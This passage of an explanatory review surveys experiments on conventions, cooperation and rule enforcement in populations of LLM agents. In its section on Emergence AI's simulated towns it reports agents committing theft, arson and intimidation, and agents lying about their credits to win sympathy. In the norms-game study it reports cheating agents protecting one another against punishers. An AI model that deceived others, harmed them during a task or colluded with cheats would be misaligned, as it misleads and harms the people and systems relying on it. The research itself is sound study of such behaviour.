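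In other settings, a single word can change agents' strategies. In a revised version of their study, Willis and colleagues used four words for each attitude. In a game about a shared resource, the word "collective" produced strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial", with all three models tested. When they reworded the whole description of the public-goods game, DeepSeek R1's strategies shifted noticeably, while those of four of the six models stayed much the same. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, warn that it is unclear whether agents in social simulations carry out what the prompt intends. It is worth testing this on single agents first and using several wordings in the main study.

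Memory involves a similar trade-off. If each agent sees only the last few rounds, the researcher knows what it was reacting to and can replay the situation exactly. If memory grows, agents can develop reputations and grudges, without which some norms could hardly exist. Copies also become less alike as their histories diverge. But the researcher must then record what each agent retrieved at every step, because an event that an agent stored but did not retrieve cannot explain what it did.

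Short games are easy to repeat and have clear payoffs, but the experimenter chooses the agents' options in advance. In a long-running world, agents can act in ways that nobody specified beforehand, but a study can usually include only a few runs. In either setting, a study needs a record of each agent's behaviour, because different individual behaviour can produce the same group totals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared a model's agents with people in repeated games on a network. The agents' overall cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it does among people, but the individual agents did not behave like individual people.

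### Hundreds of strategies written as code

Willis and colleagues made large groups affordable by asking each model to decide only once. The model reads the rules of a game, along with an instruction to be collective or exploitative, and describes a strategy in words. The description then becomes a short program that chooses between cooperating and defecting on the basis of earlier rounds. Such programs cost almost nothing to run, and a researcher can inspect them before they play. The method began in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), where strategies played the prisoner's dilemma. The February 2026 version of the larger study used six models, with 512 strategies for each attitude, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. The groups played three games, each for 20 rounds:

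- In the public-goods game, each player keeps 1 unit or pays it into a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally among all players.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the players contribute. Players who do not contribute keep 1 unit either way.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that regrows, such as fish. A single round in which everyone harvests heavily destroys it.

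Larger groups make cooperation harder. In the public-goods game, a player in a group of n gets back 2/n of each unit they contribute, which is 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64.

When every strategy was exploitative, Claude Haiku 4.5's groups earned the lowest possible payoff in the public-goods game, while DeepSeek R1's groups still did well. In the common-pool game, only Claude's groups reached the best possible result at every group size, and they did so only when every strategy was collective.

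The most useful result for the study of norms is GPT-5 Mini's disastrous performance in the collective-risk dilemma in groups of 16 or more. It failed partly because some of its strategies followed a rota, in which, for example, even-numbered players contributed in even-numbered rounds. These strategies typically defected to punish the group when others did not keep to the rota. The prompt had ruled out such schedules because the players could not communicate, so the other strategies had no information about the rota. The mistake is visible in the code, but anyone who counted punishments would have found plenty of enforcement in a group that had no shared rule.

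Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. After every generation, the 64 most successful users kept their strategies. The rest copied other users, favoring them in proportion to their success, with a 10% chance of a random change. The team ran 100 simulations for each game and group size. In groups of 64, Claude's exploitative strategies were the most common at the end in 298 of 300 simulations, and the groups achieved 5 to 20% of the welfare gain possible through cooperation. In groups of four playing the common-pool game, collective strategies led in all 100 simulations, and the groups achieved 73% of the possible gain. Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, whose successful strategies other users then copy.

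The revised version used newer models from Google and OpenAI and a different copying rule. In one set of its simulations, with groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies made up most of the population in two of the three games, while Claude's made up only 6% in each. The ranking of the models had changed, but groups of 64 still did much worse than groups of four, so the effect of group size is the more robust finding. Because fixed strategies cannot talk or adopt a new rule, the method can show which rules survive competition but not how agents would agree on one.

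### Emergence AI's five worlds

The startup Emergence AI chose the opposite design, with few agents, many possible actions and a long run. It describes the experiment in a company report, *Emergence World*, and its researchers Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account under the same title. The company built five copies of a simulated town with more than 40 locations, put ten agents in each and let them run for 15 days. Four towns used one model each. The fifth had three agents built on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Agents died if their energy ran out. They needed credits to recharge, and earned them by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on which of them deserved the credits. Agents could also pass laws with 70% approval.

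According to the company, the rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The prompts and founding constitution printed in the paper are less clear. They call violence criminal and theft illegal, and the description of the arson tool calls its use an extreme criminal act, but they contain no rule against lying or hoarding. The prompts also encourage violence in places. Just before the passage that calls violence criminal, agents read that they can gain influence by asserting "social dominance" through punching and intimidation. The conflict mediator agent had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontations among the suggested means. Misunderstanding the rules therefore can't fully explain why agents in these worlds break them.

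The crime counts below come from the company's report, and the other figures from Akkil and colleagues.

| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183, in about four days | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |

The last column, which counts deceptions, reverses the impression that Claude's world was the best behaved. Another model flagged possible lies, and the researchers checked them against records such as the credit ledger. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down, although the ledger showed it had some. The count excludes 11 flagged messages from experiments that the agents had openly declared. It also overstates the number of separate events, because one false plea to five agents counts as five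 deceptions. Akkil and colleagues trace all 29 flags in Claude's world to about six episodes.

Claude's agents also cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals. Emergence AI calls this a rubber stamp, but it could equally be ten copies of one model judging each proposal alike. Nobody ran an isolated baseline, showing each proposal to agents that had never met the others, to distinguish the two explanations.

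The company bases its boldest claim, that agents pick up bad norms from their neighbours, on the mixed world. It calls this "normative drift" and writes that Claude's agents were peaceful "in isolation" but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed world. The peaceful agents were isolated only from other models, since each lived with nine other copies of Claude. Only one Claude agent in the mixed world, Kade, turned to intimidation and theft. On the tenth day, after a Gemini agent had twice burned down its home and the library, Kade threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions. Nothing in this retaliation suggests that Kade had come to accept theft as a rule of the town.

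Grok's agents changed more, breaking rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this difference to restraint by better-behaved neighbours, but the agents' roles also differed between the two worlds. In Grok's own world, the conflict mediator ran on Grok and was in a fight within hours. In the mixed world, the mediator ran on Gemini. Akkil and colleagues respond that violations depend more on the model than on the role: the risk researcher broke rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok and 0.07% when it ran on Claude. This is evidence that the models differ, but it does not show that neighbours restrained Grok. Crime in the mixed world levelled off, but Emergence AI reports that this happened when seven of the ten agents died.

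Even the number of crimes in the mixed world is uncertain. The company's report gives 352, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237, so the breakdown is better evidence about those two agents than about mixed groups in general.

Emergence AI ran each configuration "several times", presents one representative run of each, and reports that the general pattern recurred while the numbers varied. A few runs can show that something is possible, such as that an agent which never steals among copies of itself may steal elsewhere. A difference as large as 683 crimes versus none is also unlikely to be due to chance if it keeps recurring. But a few runs are weaker evidence than they seem. If three runs with one model all ended peacefully and three with another all ended violently, chance alone would produce such a clean split one time in ten.

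The runs also cannot rank the models, although the headline of Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude the safest. Akkil and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion. They used cheaper models instead of each company's best, and the Grok version does not reason before acting.

A second season began on 29 June 2026, according to Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026). It keeps the ten roles but adds unexpected shocks and models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Rerunning the original worlds, changing only which model fills each role, would better test the first season's claims.

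## Testing whether a convention forms and how group size matters

Watching a convention form is hard in a shared folder, because agents can invent any name and may bring naming habits from training. Researchers therefore use a much smaller problem, the naming game, in which agents choose names from a fixed list and are rewarded only when their choices match. The game goes back to Luc Steels's 1995 work on how artificial agents could build a vocabulary, and experimenters have since run it with people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran it with groups of language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*.

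### How the game works

The standard version has 24 agents and a list of ten letters.

1. A program draws two agents at random.
2. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's pick. The program shuffles the list every time, so that no letter gains from coming first.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. The program adds both letters and the result to each agent's memory, which holds the agent's last five meetings.
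5. The program draws another pair and repeats the steps until the group agrees or time runs out.

The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and asks what Player 1 should pick to collect the most points. It does not mention a group or a change of partner, so agents have a reason to match their current partner but no reason to bring the whole group to one letter. The model must give its choice before its reasons so that the wording of the explanation cannot influence the choice.

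In the game, agents choose from options they are given, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident devised their own conventions. However, the game produces a clear outcome that researchers can reproduce many times.

### Fast agreement, uneven winners

Ashery and colleagues tested four models: Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each group consisted of copies of one model. At first, matches were rare and several letters were about equally popular, before one took over. Groups of every model except Llama 2 had settled on a letter by population round 15. In the same team's later papers, a population round has as many meetings as the group has agents, which would make 15 rounds equal to 360 meetings, or 30 per agent. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

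Some letters won far more often than others, whereas each should have won about equally often if the agents treated all letters alike. Sometimes the agents already favored the winning letter individually. With the whole alphabet available, for example, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly picked A before interacting with other agents, and their groups settled on A.

When the choice was between Q and M, no model showed a significant preference in its first move. Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, yet all 40 of its groups settled on M. So did all 40 groups of Llama 3 and 36 of the 40 groups of Llama 2. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, meaning that a group prefers an option that its members do not prefer when tested alone.

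The evidence is weaker for Claude, whose groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Llama 3's groups split 24 to 16 when the letters were F and J, which could easily happen by chance. The effect is clear for some models and letter pairs, but not all.

To find the source of the bias toward M, Ashery and colleagues followed Llama 3.1's choices through the first three meetings. After one meeting, the agents treated both letters almost the same. An agent that had matched kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed switched 97.3% of the time. The difference appeared after two failures. An agent that had picked M and met Q, then picked Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q next only 45% of the time. The two figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike.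 Agents in their third meeting picked M about 56% of the time, so their partners met M more often and became more likely to pick it too.

The claim that individual agents are unbiased therefore holds only when their memory is empty. Certain memories give them a preference, which a researcher could discover by giving a single agent invented histories. An isolated baseline that records only first choices will miss it. Instruction tuning is not the cause. The supplement to Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's 2024 preprint of the same title reports a test of a version of Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings. The model chose one string 50.6% of the time at first and 63% by the second meeting.

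### Overturning a settled letter

Ashery and colleagues measured how fragile a convention is by finding how few dissenters could overturn it. They started with groups in which every agent's memory contained only matches on one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always picked the other letter, regardless of what the rest of the group did. The preprint gives the smallest number of committed agents that switched the whole group to that letter.

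| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

One agent in 48 (2%) was enough to move a Llama 3 group from Q to M. Moving a Llama 2 group from M to Q took 16 agents in 24 (67%), which is a majority. The tipping point was about 25% in an experiment with people, and theoretical estimates range from 10 to 40%. These values vary too much for a tipping point measured on one model to predict another model's.

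The zero in the table means that groups of Llama 3.1 agents that began in complete agreement on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. On Lewis's account, members of a group with a convention want to conform as long as the others do. Q was therefore not a convention for Llama 3.1, even though an observer at the start would have seen perfect agreement.

The exact numbers are less reliable. Each comes from ten runs, except the one for Llama 3, which comes from three runs with a larger group of agents that had a shorter memory. For the other models, the minority had to succeed within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

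### Whether the models already knew the game

Researchers have written about coordination games for decades, and language models have learned from their papers. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be repeating a known result. This would be data leakage, which means that a test's answers were already in the training data. If agents recognise the game and know that such games end in agreement, a group that agrees looks exactly like one that has formed a convention by itself.

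Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were worse at predicting the global outcome, though many managed it. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the letters would not help, because models could still recognise the game from its structure. They suggest inventing a game that no model can have seen, but concede that this is hard to do while keeping the game relevant to human behaviour.

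They also object to a rule in the program that leaves an agent with only the matching word to choose from after a match. This would make later matches on that word trivial.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models recognise a different game from the one they are playing. They asked several models whether the game involved one other player or a whole population, and every response was one other player. A model's advice for the two-player game was to "lock in" to the first successful choice and keep it. In a group, this would prevent agreement because different pairs would lock in to different letters.

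The results from Llama 3.1 support this. After a single success, agents almost always repeated their letter, consistent with the advice. But they also adjusted to the partners they met. An agent that had succeeded with Q and then met a partner who chose M switched to M 94% of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues add that a memorised script could not explain the other results. No textbook gives M as the answer, and different models favour different letters. An agent that knew only that established conventions should persist would ignore a committed minority and have no reason to abandon Q when everyone else was using it.

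The critique shows that agreement alone is poor evidence that agents discovered how to coordinate. A model could easily have learned the rule "repeat what worked, otherwise copy your partner" from its training data, and the reply accepts that such prior knowledge is possible. However, the critique does not show that agents consult this knowledge as they play, because its questions prompt the model to recall a theory, and the last one presupposes that the game will converge. The reply shows that agents reach a shared letter through their interactions, wherever their individual rule came from. It does not show that agents without such training would behave the same way, and it describes the influence of prior knowledge as difficult to test conclusively.

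The reply says that the rule that reduces options is a standard part of the game, and that pairs which keep their own matching word can make it harder for the whole group to agree. It adds that the rule treats both letters alike, so it cannot explain collective bias or the success of committed minorities. Later work tests the objection more directly. In the published model of Flint et al., the program only adds each meeting to an agent's memory and drops the oldest, and nearly all groups still agree.

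### A toy example of group size

A simple calculation shows why group size can determine which option wins. It is a toy example, not the model used in any of these studies.

Suppose that in every round each agent looks at three others, chosen at random, and adopts the option that most of them hold. Let *p* be the share that holds option A. All three hold A with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p). The share in the next round is the sum of these:

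3p² − 2p³

A share of 0.55 grows to 0.575, 0.611 and 0.664 in the first three rounds and passes 0.98 in the seventh. A share below one half shrinks in the same way, so one half is the tipping point.

Now suppose that each agent begins by choosing A with probability 0.55. In groups of N agents, the share that starts with A has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45 / N), which is about 0.16 for 10 agents and 0.016 for 1,000. In groups of 10, fewer than half the agents start with A 26% of the time, and exactly half do another 23% of the time. With 1,000 agents, A starts behind in fewer than one group in a thousand. Small groups therefore often tip towards B, whereas large ones almost never do.

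Under the rule so far, a group can only strengthen a preference that its members already have. The group can reverse that preference if agents follow every majority for B but follow a two-to-one majority for A only 80% of the time. The next share of A is then p³ + 2.4p²(1 − p), and the tipping point rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Starting from 0.55, the share of A falls to 0.493, 0.416 and then 0.314, so a large group whose members lean towards A ends up with B. About one in ten groups of 10 agents will still start above the tipping point, with at least eight agents holding A, so small groups will show the reversal less reliably.

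### From two agents to ten thousand

Flint et al. looked for such effects in models' actual choices. Running thousands of live agents for many rounds is expensive, so they prompted each model in advance with every memory an agent could have and recorded how likely it was to choose each word. With two words to choose from, a meeting has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings has 1,365 possible memories. In the simulation, each agent looks up its current memory and draws a word according to the recorded probabilities.

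They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words from a benchmark for social stereotypes. The supplement to the preprint by Flint et al. compares the recorded probabilities with live answers from Phi-4, using 1,000 answers for each of 64 memories. The two differed significantly at the 5% level for four memories, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. Small groups of live agents also chose each word about as often as the simulated groups did. The method is therefore sound where they could check it, but the results for thousands of agents come from simulation.

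Interaction changed the agents' preferences in three ways:

- It amplified them. With "American" and "Mexican", agents already leaned towards "Mexican", and groups chose it more often than single agents did.
- It created them. With "White" and "African", agents started out neutral, but groups favoured "African".
- It reversed them. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups settled on "gay".

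The standard mathematical version of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed leaning, produces only amplification. The other effects require preferences that depend on memory, like the changed rule in the toy example. These effects also depend on which model the agents are built on. The initial preference between "her" and "his" was nearly the same for all four models, but groups of Phi-4 and QwQ agents settled on "her" and groups of the other two on "his".

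Larger groups always made the result more predictable. With GPT-4o, the chance of agreeing on "African" was 60% in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, and 98% in groups of 100, and it was practically certain in groups of 1,000. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck can fill most of the agents' memories within a few rounds. A larger group stays mixed for longer, which gives the agents' slight preference time to take effect.

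The group size at which the same word always wins varied widely. Llama needed two agents for "short" and "tall", while QwQ needed about 10,000 for "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a study comparing single agents with groups of five would have missed it. Flint et al. also let agents add a short justification to their choices. Groups still created preferences that strengthened with size, but whether reversals still occur in this version needs further testing.

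These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the winning convention differs even among them, so the exact thresholds are unlikely to apply to current models.

### Infinitely large groups

In a group of unlimited size chance averages out, and an equation can follow the group exactly. Flint et al. write *x*ₖ for the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*. It changes according to

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

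The first term counts agents that leave state *k* when a new meeting enters their memory, and the second counts agents that arrive in it. An agent in state *i* meets one in state *j* with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that the first agent's memory is in state *k* after the meeting. All these chances come from the model's recorded probabilities.

Complete agreement on one word is a balance point of this equation if agents who remember only that word keep choosing it. Flint et al. then check whether the agreement is stable, meaning that the group returns to the word after a slight disturbance rather than moving further away. This explains why some groups never agreed. With Llama, agreement on either "less" or "more" is unstable, so large groups remain mixed however long they play.

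The preprint's figures show that, for GPT-4o and Phi-4, both words in each of the eleven pairs are stable conventions. Large groups that start with empty memories still always settle on the same word in each pair, because their starting point lies on that word's side of the tipping point.

This complicates an otherwise good test for conventions, which is to restart a group many times and see whether another option sometimes wins. Anagnou and Salge point out that the same pattern can count as a norm in a small group but not in a large one, because the large group never reaches the alternative. Researchers can get around this by starting some groups in agreement on the losing option. If the groups stay there, the alternative is workable in Lewis's sense, and the usual winner wins because of the starting conditions. If they leave, as Llama 3.1 left Q, the losing option was never a real alternative.

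The theory also qualifies Quadir's claim in the university's press release that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal" such group outcomes. In the naming game, the equation predicts the group's behaviour from one model's answers to 1,365 prompts. A single-agent test fails to predict that behaviour when it covers only an empty memory. Working agents have histories of thousands of messages, so nobody could test every possible memory, and running the group is the only practical test.

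Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can also matter. Flint et al. found similar patterns at several temperatures, but De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, found large effects in another version of the game. In that version, each agent keeps a list of words, and a listener answers yes or no to a word that another agent proposes. With 150 agents, a higher temperature slowed agreement among copies of a small Llama model and sped it up among copies of Microsoft's Phi-3. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 agents built up lists averaging more than 30 words and had still not agreed after 175,000 exchanges. A study that reports a failure to form a convention should therefore give the temperature and the exact wording of the question.

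### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

In August 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reported on a different experiment. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, the story is based on "AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale", published in *Science Advances* in 2026. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia posted the preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, in 2024.

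Half the agents begin with one option and half with the other. The options have names such as "k" and "z". The program picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asks which option it supports. Agents have no memory and get no reward for agreeing. Because models tend to choose some names over others, the program keeps swapping the names at random, which cancels out mild biases toward particular names.

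De Marzo and colleagues describe an agent's response with one number, β, which they call the majority force. If *m* is the lead of the first option, from −1 when nobody supports it to 1 when everybody does, the probability that the agent chooses it is

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

This is the same S-shaped curve that El and colleagues borrowed from the physics of magnets. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that *m* is 0.2. With β = 1, the agent joins the larger side about 60% of the time, which reproduces the split. With β = 3.75, it does so 82% of the time, and the majority grows. The curve fitted nine of the ten models tested well. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

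A β above 1 creates a majority but does not guarantee that everyone joins it. Even when the group is unanimous, each agent that the program picks will choose the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, roughly N × e^(−2β) will therefore disagree with the majority at any time. This number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. The threshold is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. With β = 2, about 20 of the 1,000 would disagree at any time, and complete agreement would be extremely rare.

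For most models β also shrinks as the list of other agents grows, so agreement is practical only up to a certain group size. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested.

The preprint's average times to agreement come from five runs at most group sizes, but the headline figure, for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, comes from a single run. De Marzo and colleagues also report that the limit on group size grows exponentially with a model's score on a general knowledge test, and they compare this limit with the number of relationships that people can maintain. The trend is based on fewer than ten models, and the comparison with people is even weaker because the agents only read a list of choices and maintain no relationships.

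A difference between the tasks explains most of the apparent conflict between this study and Flint et al., whose larger groups agreed more predictably. An agent in Flint et al.'s naming game remembers five meetings regardless of group size, while De Marzo's agents must read a list that grows with the group. The studies also define agreement differently. If ten agents in 1,000 dissent, De Marzo and colleagues count the group as divided, but Flint et al. would count it as agreeing because two random members would still match 98% of the time.

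The experiment shows that many models follow a majority without being instructed to. The original prompt calls the other agents "your friends", which might encourage this, but the results were similar when other prompts called them just "people", at least for the more advanced models. The experiment also does not show a convention in Lewis's sense, because the agents gain nothing by matching and so have no coordination problem to solve. The tendency to follow a majority could help an existing convention spread, but it could also spread a mistake, because an agent that follows the majority has no independent check on whether the majority is right.

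### Who meets whom

In most of these experiments, any agent can meet or observe any other, which is rare among deployed agents. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed groups of 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on fixed networks, using the probabilities Flint et al. had recorded.

In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won on every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". When any agent could meet any other, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run in larger groups. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. The outcome was again more predictable in larger groups, but which word won depended on the network. Agreement also took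 up to twelve times as long on the sparsest networks, so a researcher who stops a run too early may wrongly conclude that no convention forms.

The network had its greatest effect on committed minorities. Passaro and colleagues built a network in which a few agents had many contacts and most had only a few. A median of 3% of the group was enough to overturn a convention when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, compared with 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. For most models, conventions were also easier to overturn on networks than in groups where everyone could meet. An agent whose posts everyone reads may therefore have more influence than a dozen that work in private folders, so estimates of a convention's stability should start from a record of who can reach whom.

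## Testing whether agents enforce a rule

Conventions are largely self-enforcing, but a rule that burdens its followers, such as adding a checksum to every file name in a shared folder, is harder to maintain. When such a rule lasts, the threat of a sanction may sustain it, and a researcher can test this directly.

### Planting a violation

The test starts with a violation that the researcher controls. Records of a public platform such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may show agents correcting one another, but nobody chose who broke the rule there or who saw it. In the shared folder, the researcher can add a scripted agent and proceed as follows:

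1. The scripted agent saves some files without checksums. In matched runs it saves the same files with checksums, which shows how often the others would rebuke a newcomer anyway.
2. The researcher lists the agents that opened the files, since only they had a chance to object.
3. For each of these agents, the researcher records whether it objected, what the objection cost it and whether the missing checksum had harmed it.
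4. The researcher blocks every means of punishment and counts how many new files still carry checksums.

A model that has learned to review other people's work may point out a missing checksum out of habit, so it is better evidence of a norm when an agent gives up its own credits or working time to punish the offender, particularly if the missing checksum did not harm that agent. To look for a metanorm, the researcher can plant a second scripted agent that opens the faulty file and ignores the missing checksum. A group with a metanorm would punish this agent too.

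In the last step, the agents have to know that punishment has stopped, or they may keep complying out of caution. Punishment should continue in some runs, because compliance might fade over time anyway. If compliance drops only in the runs where punishment has stopped, sanctions were maintaining it. Compliance that persists is harder to interpret. Anagnou and Salge point out that the agents may have internalised a rule that their group once enforced, as people do. The agents may also have learned the rule in training, in which case people once maintained it but these agents never did. Comparing them with a group that could never punish anybody helps to distinguish these explanations. If that group complies just as much, sanctions had little effect on compliance.

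### Axelrod's two games

Axelrod's 1986 norms game is still the usual starting point for work on enforcement. Each of its twenty simulated players has two traits that range from 0 to 1, boldness (its readiness to cheat) and vengefulness (its readiness to punish). Every chance to cheat comes with a known probability *S* that any given player will see the cheating. A player cheats if its boldness is greater than *S*, and each player that sees this punishes the cheater with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) lists the payoffs.

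| Event | Effect on the target or cheat | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| A player cheats | The cheat gains 3 | Every other player loses 1 |
| A player punishes a cheat | The cheat loses 9 | The punisher loses 2 |
| A player punishes someone who let a cheat off (metanorms game only) | The lenient player loses 9 | The punisher loses 2 |

After four rounds, the most successful players leave two copies of themselves, the least successful leave none, and a few traits change at random.

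Punishment strongly deters cheating in this game as long as players are willing to punish. If everyone's vengefulness is one half, a cheat can expect 19 × *S* × ½ punishments and lose 85.5 × *S* points. Cheating gains 3 points, so it is worthwhile only if *S* is below about 0.035. But the punisher loses 2 points for each punishment, while everybody shares the benefit. Players that leave the punishing to others score higher and leave more copies, so vengefulness declines, cheating becomes worthwhile and the norm collapses.

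In the metanorms game, players can punish those who cheat and those who see cheating but don't punish it. A single trait, vengefulness, sets how likely a player is to do either. In 1986, Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations, and the norm against cheating held every time. Galan and Izquierdo later ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations and found that the norm usually collapsed eventually.

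The norm failed because it had made cheating rare. Once boldness is very low, players cheat only when almost nobody will see it, so a player that fails to punish cheating is hardly ever caught. Vengefulness can then drift down until cheating is worthwhile again. Raising the reward for cheating from 3 to 10 points made the norm hold in almost all runs, because players kept cheating often enough for others to catch those who failed to punish it. The result also depends on very harsh metapunishment. The norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten both the points a metapunisher loses and the points the metapunished player loses.

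A group of AI agents that has behaved well for a hundred rounds may have stopped enforcing its rule without anyone noticing. Researchers could detect this by planting violations at intervals throughout a run, but not by planting a single one at the start.

### Cheating and punishment in words

In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) had seven GPT-4 agents play a version of Axelrod's norms game. Each agent either took a test honestly, for about 50 points, or cheated, for an average of 30 more. The scores were then announced, which revealed who had cheated, and the agents took turns discussing them. A speaker could choose the next speaker or give up 20 points to deduct 90 from another agent. These payoffs are ten times Axelrod's. The prompt gave each agent's boldness and vengefulness as scores out of 7.

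Groups with high scores on both traits punished the most, and groups with a low score on either punished little. This mainly shows that the agents followed their prompts. The variation among the ten high-scoring groups is more interesting. In two of them nobody punished anyone, in one everyone punished everyone, and the rest fell in between.

In two of these groups nearly all the agents cheated, and those that punished cheating were punished in turn, because the others judged this to be "behavior that disrupted order". Horiguchi and colleagues call this a type of metanorm, but it is closer to the reverse of Axelrod's, under which agents are punished for *failing* to punish. The cheats may also have been protecting each other rather than enforcing a rule. In two other groups, a cheat retaliated against an honest agent that had punished another cheat, and the agents described this in their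 reasoning as protecting those who used the same strategy. Planting an agent that punishes cheating could help to distinguish a rule from an alliance. If honest agents also punish it, the group probably has a rule against punishing, but if only cheats do, they may simply be defending themselves.

Horiguchi and colleagues also let the traits evolve for 40 generations. Punishment increased and then leveled off, while boldness and vengefulness fluctuated around moderate values. In another version, each agent had a personality description of about ten words, which a model rephrased each generation. Cheating remained common in one of the five populations and quickly disappeared in two. Groups can therefore end up with different levels of honesty, although the outcome depended partly on their starting personalities.

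### Withholding help as a punishment

An agent can also punish another by refusing to help it. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this with the donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play twelve rounds. In every round a program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give. The other receives double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a donor has to rely on agents other than its recipient to reward its generosity.

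The donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. This lets the donor distinguish a miser from an agent that refused to help a miser. After the game, the richest half survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and each write their own in one sentence. The process continues for ten generations.

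Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation rose over the generations on average. With GPT-4o, it fell in all five runs, though only slightly in absolute terms. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs before falling sharply. Three of the five Claude runs succeeded, and in those the first generation gave away 50 to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47% in the two that failed.

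In a second version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude's populations did better than before, but they punished in only 0.06% of encounters, a handful of times across all five runs. The threat of punishment alone may have caused the improvement, but with so few runs and so much variation between them, it could also be due to chance.

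It is also unclear how much of the original rise in cooperation came from agents rewarding generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the model may have made the strategies kinder each time it rewrote them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in its own experiment with a neutral condition, in which success does not determine which strategies survive.

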